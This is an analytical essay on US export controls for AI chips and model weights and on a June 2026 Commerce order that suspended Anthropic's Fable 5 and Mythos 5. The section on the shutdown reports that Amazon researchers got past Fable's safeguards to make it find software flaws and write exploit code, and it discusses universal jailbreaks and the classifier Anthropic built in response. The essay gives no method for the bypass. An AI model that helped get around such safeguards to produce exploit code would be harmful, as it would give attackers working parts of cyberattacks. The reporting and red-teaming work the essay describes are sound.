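Safety was another argument for the limits. While American companies hold most of the compute, American regulators could in theory make them slow down or take precautions. If the United States helps three or four other countries reach the frontier, each will have more reason to cut corners on safety, and an agreement to be careful will be harder to reach. This argument works only if the US government uses its control to make AI safer. The Carnegie Endowment left open whether the incoming Trump administration would want to do so.

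People who wanted to export more widely often expected AI to spread over decades, like earlier general-purpose technologies. On that timescale, a short lead matters less than whose chips and cloud services the rest of the world adopts, because switching later is expensive. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how fast AI would improve. On that point, its rapid progress since then favours those who wanted tighter limits, but it doesn't show that caps on 100 or more countries were a good way to protect the lead.

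### The main objections

Many people objected that the rule would turn friendly countries away from the United States. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. The European Commission complained that the rule gave dozens of countries second-tier status and argued that EU members should be able to buy American chips without limits. Chipmakers such as Nvidia warned that customers would turn to China.

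CSIS thought it more likely that middle-group countries would gradually build modest AI industries of their own that were good enough to reduce their dependence on Washington. Malaysia had the most to lose, as SemiAnalysis projected that its data-centre capacity would grow from about 100 megawatts in 2023 to around 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, which would have made it one of the largest hosts in the world.

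Defenders of the rule could reply that few of these countries were likely to train frontier models. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, asked on ChinaTalk whether a small cloud company in Nepal that couldn't meet the security standards should be building an AI data centre at all. CSIS answered that forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it probably won't win. That seems right about diplomacy, but nobody can say how far countries would have turned away from the United States, because the rule never operated as planned. China also had too few chips to replace American suppliers quickly.

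The rule exempted published weights, so a company in India or the UAE that used American chips to train a very large model could keep it closed and accept American control over its export, or publish it and avoid the licence requirement. CSIS warned that this would push middle-group countries towards open-weight AI, where China was the most prolific contributor. A company that planned to sell access to its model had good reason not to publish it, so the incentive was probably strongest for governments and research institutes. Even so, the exemption was a real weakness in the rule, because a developer could escape the control completely by publishing its model, which is also the way to spread it furthest.

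### What became of the rule

BIS stopped enforcing the rule but did not rescind it, although news reports from May 2025 and many later accounts say that the Trump administration did. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, traces the confusion to the department's announcement, which was published in two versions. In one, the department said that it had "announced" a rescission, and in the other that it had "initiated" one. It later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. In May 2026, a year after the announcement, GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect.

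BIS confirmed this in July 2026 in another rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). BIS said the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, but that it was enforcing the requirement only for certain countries and for companies with parents in embargoed countries or Macau. The formal rescission took effect on November 19, 2026, as part of a new chip rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule also removed the control on model weights and the universal status for cloud companies.

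For 18 months, the United States had a control on the weights of the largest closed models but had promised not to enforce it. It now has no general control of that kind.

The administration also considered replacing the caps with rules based on the size of each project. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, a draft from early 2026 would have given quick approval to shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s. Buyers of more chips would have had to accept inspections by American officials. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have needed its government to negotiate with Washington, and would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. The department withdrew the draft in March, but it had already tried a similar bargain in the Gulf.

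### The campuses in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Trump visited the Gulf the same week his administration dropped the Biden rule. During the trip, the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI and announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that G42, an Emirati AI company, would build. Its planned capacity of 5 gigawatts was more than SemiAnalysis had projected for all of Malaysia in 2027. OpenAI soon announced that it and Oracle would operate a 1-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

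Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 Humain and Elon Musk's xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre there. The same month, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

By CSIS's conversion, the 35,000 GB300s licensed to a single company equal about 133,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the Biden rule's ordinary cap for a whole middle-group country. But the rule would also have let a trusted Emirati company hold about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 270,000 by the end of 2026, and the licbensed amount falls between those limits. At that stage, the Trump administration was not much more generous with chips than the Biden rule would have been. The main differences were that it negotiated each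 deal separately and asked for money.

Tom's Hardware reports that licences for Nvidia and another American chipmaker, Cerebras, to supply the two countries required the buyer's country to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States for every dollar it spent on AI infrastructure domestically. The Biden rule also linked building abroad to building in the United States, but it put the obligation on American cloud companies instead of foreign buyers. Before Trump took office, the Carnegie Endowment had described this kind of approach as a middle course in which the United States uses access to its AI technology to win concessions.

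### Chips without a licence

The UAE got much better terms in July 2026. The new rule allows approved organisations there to receive any number of advanced chips without a licence. It approves Emirati government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies can apply, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. Anthropic isn't on the list, possibly because it had no plans to build there, but the rule doesn't include a reason.

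BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's military cooperation against Iran, its investment of over $1 trillion in the United States and its improved export enforcement. BIS kept an export control officer in the UAE, and its bans on certain uses and users still apply. Unlisted Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need a licence. But BIS said it would look favourably on chip licence applications involving one unlisted company, MGX.

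G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval, which expires on April 6, 2027. BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep it. The US government is using access to chips to get a foreign AI company to move its legal home to the United States, whereas the usual worry is that American companies will leave. If G42 becomes American, American courts and regulators will also be able to reach it more easily.

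Saudi Arabia remains under tighter control. Since 2023, it has been in a group of countries that need a licence for advanced chips, and the November 2026 chip rule keeps that requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule keeps the exception for approved organisations in the UAE.

### Has Washington loosened its hold on American labs?

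The July 2026 rule contains neither the Biden rule's 7% limit nor its requirement to get permission before training the largest closed models in the UAE. OpenAI or xAI can now buy as many chips for Abu Dhabi as it can afford, and this rule doesn't prevent it from training its next frontier model on them.

The government has kept more control over the companies themselves. It approved the eight American companies as US-headquartered firms, so OpenAI would lose the basis for its approval if it moved its legal home to Abu Dhabi. It would then need the commerce secretary's permission to keep buying chips without a licence. The Biden rule had no comparable penalty for moving to an allied country. In this respect, the Gulf arrangement gives a lab a stronger reason to stay American, even if much of its compute is abroad.

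BIS can also withdraw these approvals as easily as it granted them. Export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public, and the July rule took effect four days before its official publication. An American operator in Abu Dhabi must obey American export law and sanctions, and the campus will need new American chips every few years.

But withdrawing an approval only stops new deliveries. The chips already delivered stay in the UAE, which controls the land, the power supply and the police. If the US government ordered an American company to shut down a data centre in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati government ordered the company to keep it running, the company would have to disobey one of them. Today the UAE would probably give way, because refusing would risk its supply of chips and American military support. It would have more reason to refuse if it already had several gigawatts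 of working machines and believed that the models running on them were about to become decisive. Aschenbrenner warned about this situation, and the licence terms offer little protection against it.

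## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing security flaws before attackers do. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both versions from foreigners, and by that night nobody could use either. The US government had never used export controls to take an AI model off the market.

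### From launch to shutdown

Officials distrusted Anthropic's handling of Mythos well before the launch. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that the company had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get an earlier version of Mythos. The administration approved the list, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

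The immediate trigger came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers got around some of Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, then told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier lab's models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

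Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Digital Today, citing Politico, wrote that officials had asked the company to take both models down voluntarily within 24 hours. But a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to remove the models, and would say only that they were a national-security threat.

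According to the source's timeline, Anthropic's 90-minute deadline ran from the phone call and expired at 2:30 p.m. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Some later accounts say instead that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the letter.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but did not say how.

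The order covered foreign companies and everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic employees in that group. Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries, but it had no reliable way to check the nationality of other users, including those in the United States, in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running.

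### How dangerous was the bypass?

The officials argued that Anthropic had put a product ahead of safety. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, said the bypass gave users the working parts of a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes another White House official, who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

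Anthropic replied the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company also warned that withdrawing models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

Anthropic later tested this claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models had found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could also write code to exploit the one flaw. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

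Anthropic has the better evidence on the finding, but officials could worry about Fable without relying much on it. Anthropic had said that its Mythos models were too dangerous for general release, and Fable was the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. The company had also said that someone would probably eventually find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. If someone did, anyone with a subscription might gain hacking abilities that Anthropic reserved for selected partners.

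This is a reasonable argument against releasing Fable at all, but it doesn't explain the rush. According to people close to Anthropic, the company had told the government about the launch several times and the government hadn't objected. By June 12, only Amazon's report, which showed a minor bypass, was new.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend and met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

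The second letter didn't change the restrictions on Fable. For the next four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could legally work with the version that had fewer safeguards but needed a licence to work with the safer one.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and the next day Anthropic began restoring Fable to users worldwide. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic says that in more than 99% of cases it blocks the technique Amazon found. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, which then go to an older model. Anthropic said testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

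Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to any new model that significantly advances capabilities that matter for national security, so that officials can test both the model and its safeguards. It will tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and provide staff and compute for joint research. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The current proposal would rate a bypass on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first of these, since weaker models could do the same things.

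Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers for a company that sued over the order, explains that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The lawyers point out that the June 30 letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

Sources disagree about who could use Mythos 5 after June 30. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said that neither model needed a licence any longer, but Atlantic Council describes Mythos 5 as confined to approved US organisations. Both are consistent with Anthropic's own account, which says it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government on access for its other partners, at home and abroad. So the legal restriction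 had gone, but Anthropic was still consulting the government about whom to serve. Mythos 5 had never been available to the general public.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

In the letter, Lutnick used two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Before the letter leaked, Just Security had assumed that it relied on a different power, the one over weapons of mass destruction.

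One was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for any item the regulations cover if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence" user, or be put to such a use, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

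Congress attached conditions to the ECRA power. The government is supposed to identify the technologies through a process that includes several agencies and a public comment period. It must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well they would stop it from spreading abroad. Congress also noted in the act that controls by one country alone generally work less well on items widely available from foreign sources.

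Foreign availability is therefore a serious problem for the order if the concern was what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do, because a Chinese model could do it too. It is much less of a problem if the concern was the full ability of Mythos, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Lutnick didn't make clear in his letter which of these he meant.

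On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had followed the required process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because "is informed" letters don't go through the same process as licence applications. That fairly describes how BIS normally handles such letters, but it doesn't explain how Fable and Mythos came to count as emerging technologies under a law with its own procedure for identifying them.

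### Is using a model an export?

Most customers never receive a copy of Fable's weights. They send a prompt to a server and get an answer back. The order applies to those customers only if the government treats that exchange as an export.

For years, BIS had taken the opposite view, that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if they don't receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on since and which were still on the BIS website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests it read the law the same way.

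The rules on deemed exports raise a similar difficulty over foreigners inside the United States. Harvard Law Review notes that when BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access alone isn't a "release", because it doesn't reveal the technology. The rules also leave out object code, so a foreign programmer in California can receive a complete working program without a deemed export taking place. It would therefore be odd to count typing questions into a program as a deemed export.

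The object-code exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States, so it wouldn't protect a lab that sent a program abroad. It is also unclear whether model weights count as object code, source code or something else, because the drafters weren't thinking about AI.

Lutnick also applied section 744.22, a rule about certain countries, to the whole world. An ordinary use of the section would be to require a licence for military intelligence services in China or Russia. Lutnick's order required one even for a Canadian lawyer or a British government laboratory, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for that.

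The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights would not have given BIS a better basis for the order, even if BIS had enforced it, because it covered the weights themselves, not the use of a running model. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have sometimes treated published code as protected speech.

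Anthropic could also have argued that Fable was exempt as widely disseminated software, an argument Harvard Law Review considers plausible. This seems weaker than the argument about remote access, because Anthropic had sold access to Fable widely but had never let customers copy the program or pass it on.

### What the government could have argued

The government could have defended the order's worldwide scope by relying on the word "diversion". A Russian intelligence officer can open an account in Toronto or pay someone in Berlin to run prompts. Since Anthropic couldn't reliably check who its users were, BIS could have argued that a ban covering only a few countries would be easy to evade. But many exporters face this problem, and the usual response is to require better checks on customers. The diversion argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whose identities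 it knew, had to lose access the same day.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, is a more direct objection to the argument about remote access. The copy is imperfect but can gain much of the original's ability. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign labs have done this with its models, so it would have been awkward for the company to deny that access can transfer capability. Harvard Law Review replies that people can also work out source code from object code with enough effort, yet the regulations still don't treat releasing object code as releasing source code. Because distillation also requires so many queries, the risk could justify limiting their volume or acting against suspicious accounts, but it is a poor reason to stop a customer from asking one question.

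The government could also have claimed that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use an item they cover, such as software for cyberattacks. An answer that taught a foreign user how to build such software might then be an export, even if the model's weights never moved. This argument avoids the problem of "release" because the user plainly receives the answer.

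I see no flaw in that argument when the answer is dangerous. But most requests to Fable have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, and Lutnick required a licence for the models, not for particular kinds of output. Rozenshtein concludes that the government could justify a blanket ban only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. If Anthropic reported their views correctly, the Commerce Department's own testers would have made that claim harder to prove.

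The government's legal position was therefore strongest as applied to Anthropic employees who could handle the model weights and weakest as applied to ordinary customers, who were the reason the order had such a large commercial effect.

### Why no court ruled

Anthropic didn't challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, and needed the Commerce Department's cooperation to get its models back online.

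Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, makes software that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company filed its complaint in Washington on June 23, asked the court to throw out the order, and planned to ask for an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA and IEEPA and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets people challenge federal agencies' decisions.

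A week later the government withdrew the controls. Legion regained access to the model and dropped the case (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Legion's lawyer said the case had been about whether an agency could shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", but no judge ruled on that question.

Legion might have struggled in court even if the controls had lasted. ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the company would probably have had to show that the department had exceeded its legal powers altogether or violated the Constitution. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security.

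Any future challenger will have a similar problem with timing. The controls lasted 18 days, while Anthropic's challenges to the Pentagon took months. If the government lifts an order as soon as a company agrees to its terms, it can repeatedly use a power that a court might strike down at trial. The company's best chance would be an emergency ruling in the first few days, but to ask for one it would have to sue the officials it is negotiating with.

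### Foreign staff

The order disrupted work at Anthropic because many employees were born abroad and need the company's models to do their jobs. It applied to engineers on work visas but not to employees who had become citizens or permanent residents. Rozenshtein pointed out that the government might have locked out some of the people who could fix the problem it was worried about.

It is hard to say how much of a US lab's staff such a rule would cover. The nearest well-known figure comes from the think tank MacroPolo, which studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that about 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The sample includes universities, and a Chinese degree doesn't show a person's current citizenship, so the figure doesn't measure the share of staff who would need a licence. But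 it suggests that a lasting ban on foreign staff would hurt American labs badly.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* relays a report that before June, officials had discussed keeping foreign employees away from frontier models, but left the idea out of Trump's June executive order after companies objected. About a week before the Anthropic letter, a presidential memorandum on national security took a different approach. It directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their best models, including by helping to vet staff.

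Vetting would let the government distinguish between jobs. A foreign employee who can copy the weights of an unreleased model presents far more risk than one who works on billing. An employee who tests whether a model can help design a biological weapon may also present a high risk, since the answers could be controlled information. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a public framework that sets checks according to this kind of risk. This seems better than a rule based on nationality alone, which would cover every British and Canadian engineer and miss any American willing to sell secrets. Vetting would still be intrusive, and a slow process could drive people to jobs in London or Toronto.

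### What the order held in place

The order stopped service within hours because Anthropic ran the models on machines it controlled and chose to obey. The same order would not have stopped people from running an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

The order was also very imprecise. The Americans who lost access included security teams that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. If labs respond by building ways to check users' nationality, a future order would be less disruptive in the US, and the government might be quicker to issue one.

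At most, the order delayed foreigners' use of the models Anthropic had built and gave Chinese labs less opportunity to distil them. It did not move Anthropic or its weights, limit what the company could train next, or take any ability away from foreign labs.

But the letter temporarily closed the gap in the controls on moving weights abroad, although that wasn't its purpose. From June 12 to June 30, Anthropic would have needed a licence to send either model out of the country. The law probably did more to keep the weights in the United States during that period than it has since.

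Reincorporating abroad wouldn't have freed Anthropic from the order, which applied to the models wherever their owner was incorporated. A foreign parent company serving them from American data centres would still have needed a licence. A lab could reduce its exposure only by also training and serving its models abroad, and even then the US government could try to control models that contained enough American technology.

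### Voluntary review after June

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that suggested a more relaxed policy. It told agencies to create a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out using that framework to create a mandatory licensing system.

OpenAI, the next company to release a major model, gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26, after sharing their names with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. OpenAI didn't want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

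As far as the public knows, the government had not sent OpenAI a licence requirement, but OpenAI had just seen it shut down a rival's best models. When a congressman asked at the July hearing how the government could make the next lab come forward voluntarily, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

This is why critics with different politics describe the result as de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technological development, did so on June 26 in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The left-leaning Center for American Progress made the same criticism at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same,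 but objected that a president could use an unwritten system to reward allies and punish opponents.

The charge is largely right, although the system lacks some features of ordinary licensing. A company applying for a licence usually knows which products need one, what standard it must meet and how to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) agrees that it is reasonable to review powerful models before release, but argues that the government could publish the thresholds and keep its tests secret. Export controls on encryption and computer hardware have worked this way for decades. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies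 from sharing models with other governments.

Secrecy has some advantages for the government. Developers can stay just below a threshold if it's published, and officials can change an informal process quickly as models improve. But a company can't plan around a rule it hasn't seen, and investors have to guess at the risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed the June controls and the Pentagon's designation in its share-sale prospectus among events that could harm the business. Anthropic also warned that similar actions could happen again and could damage its reputation whatever their outcome. Companies have to disclose risks in a prospectus, so the warning isn't a forecast.

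### Writing the power into law

Days before the shutdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside testing had found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. After the order, the company repeated that the government should have this power under a fair and transparent law. It therefore disagreed with the administration more about procedure and evidence than about whether the government should ever stop a release.

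The Atlantic Council proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a widely used model. The government would send the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. BIS could act only on a written finding by CAISI. The 30-day limit would have made no difference in June, because the controls lasted only 18 days. Requiring a written finding might have made a difference, since officials would have had to explain why they were suspending Fable over flaws that weaker models could also find.

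By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, which the publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, so officials would have had to decide about Fable before June 9 instead of three days later. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government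 limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if the new Congress passed it in January and Trump signed it at once, they wouldn't apply until mid-2028. Until then, the Commerce Department could send another lab the kind of letter it sent to Anthropic. Perhaps it could do so afterwards too, unless Congress also restricts "is informed" letters.

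## How foreign customers and rival developers responded to the June 2026 order

While Anthropic's two models were offline, rival developers advertised AI that Washington couldn't switch off, and foreign leaders complained to President Trump in person. Critics predicted that American labs would permanently lose foreign customers. Traffic data from the following months give little support to that prediction, but they don't cover many of the governments and large companies with the most reason to worry about being cut off.

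### What the rivals were selling

The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, began rolling out its GLM-5.2 model on June 13, the day after the order. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe the rollout as the market's reply to Washington. They note that Z.ai promised access without borders and released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it.

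Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 was a less immediate reply to the order than it sounds. Only subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan got the model that Saturday, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, and SemiAnalysis dates the downloadable weights to June 16. Z.ai must also have trained the model before it knew about the order, so the order may have affected the launch date and the advertising but not the decision to build the model. Interconnects found the weekend launch odd, but thought Z.ai was exploiting a different grievance, anger at Anthropic's undisclosed safeguards against AI researchers.

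*Sakana Fugu*, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, advertises the company's Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Fugu Ultra is a language model that divides up a hard task, sends the parts to other models and combines their answers, so it can switch suppliers if one cuts off access. But most of the best models are American, so an order covering every American lab would probably weaken it severely. A Sakana AI spokesperson said the timing of the launch was "entirely coincidental", according to The Next Web (2026).

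Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The city published it on June 14, two days after the order, which is too little time to have planned and built it in response. Their best example of a changed sales pitch comes from the American defence contractor Palantir, which urged its customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

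### Complaints, promises and spending

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days after the shutdown. At a lunch with Trump and the heads of the main labs, President Emmanuel Macron warned that America's ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt its own AI companies as well as their customers, according to National Law Review. He said it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset".

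Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron was still trying to get the American models, exploring access through "trusted partners" and discussing options with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Earlier that month, before the order, the European Commission had announced its own plan to depend less on foreign technology.

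Governments in the EU, the Gulf, India, Japan and South Korea are spending substantial sums on national AI programmes. Almost all of these programmes rely on Nvidia chips, and most have American partners. According to National Law Review, American models underlie more than a third of the national projects that start from an open model. The UAE's K2 Think and Singapore's main national model both use Qwen. South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national programme because Naver had used components it hadn't trained independently.

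National Law Review concludes that such projects only repackage the choice between Washington and Beijing, which is a little harsh. A government that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever happens in either capital, so it avoids the kind of shutdown that Anthropic's customers experienced. It still depends on others for its next chips and probably for its next base model.

Lindy, an American start-up, did change its systems, moving all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek because of price. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said the switch saves millions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

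### Does denying access speed up the loss of the lead?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that American restrictions help Chinese AI developers. They write that after three years of restrictions on chips, Chinese labs were at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost, because the restrictions had forced China to build a cheap, self-sufficient industry and then give its models away. They expect controls on models to backfire in a similar way, because foreign companies that build products on American models will look for replacements once they have seen access vanish overnight, and the easiest ones to find are Chinese.

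The argument about chips is hard to test because Chinese labs caught up while the controls were in force, but might have caught up faster with all the chips they wanted. The argument about models leads to a clear prediction that customers would leave American models faster after June 12 than before.

The evidence cited for this claim is a figure from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one account. Chinese models' share of traffic there rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% in 2026. But *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported the same figure in February, almost four months before the order.

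Graylin and Rosenwasser object to shutting out foreigners, but they support rules for domestic labs. They point out that China already requires a security assessment before any public launch, and that more than 700 generative models had gone through one by the end of 2025. This is a fair answer to the claim that Chinese labs face no rules. It doesn't show that Beijing would hold back a strong model because it was dangerous, since much of the Chinese review concerns what content a model may produce.

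### Did customers leave?

The table gives OpenRouter's weekly totals in trillions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and companies pay for. The June figures come from a series by Song Xinyue, a reporter at a Chinese business newspaper, beginning with *Chinese AI models lead for a sixth week* (2026). The July figures come from World Journal's *Chinese AI models lead the world in use*, and the last two rows come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The Chinese and American columns include only the nine or ten most-used models each week, so both are undercounts.

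| Week in 2026 | Chinese models | US models | All traffic | Chinese share of all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1–7 | 14.2 | 3.2 | 36.1 | 39% |
| June 8–14 | 18.4 | 5.7 | 44.6 | 41% |
| June 15–21 | 18.8 | 5.8 | 46.7 | 40% |
| June 22–28 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 46.7 | 44% |
| July 20–26 | 33.0 | 2.3 | 58.0 | 57% |
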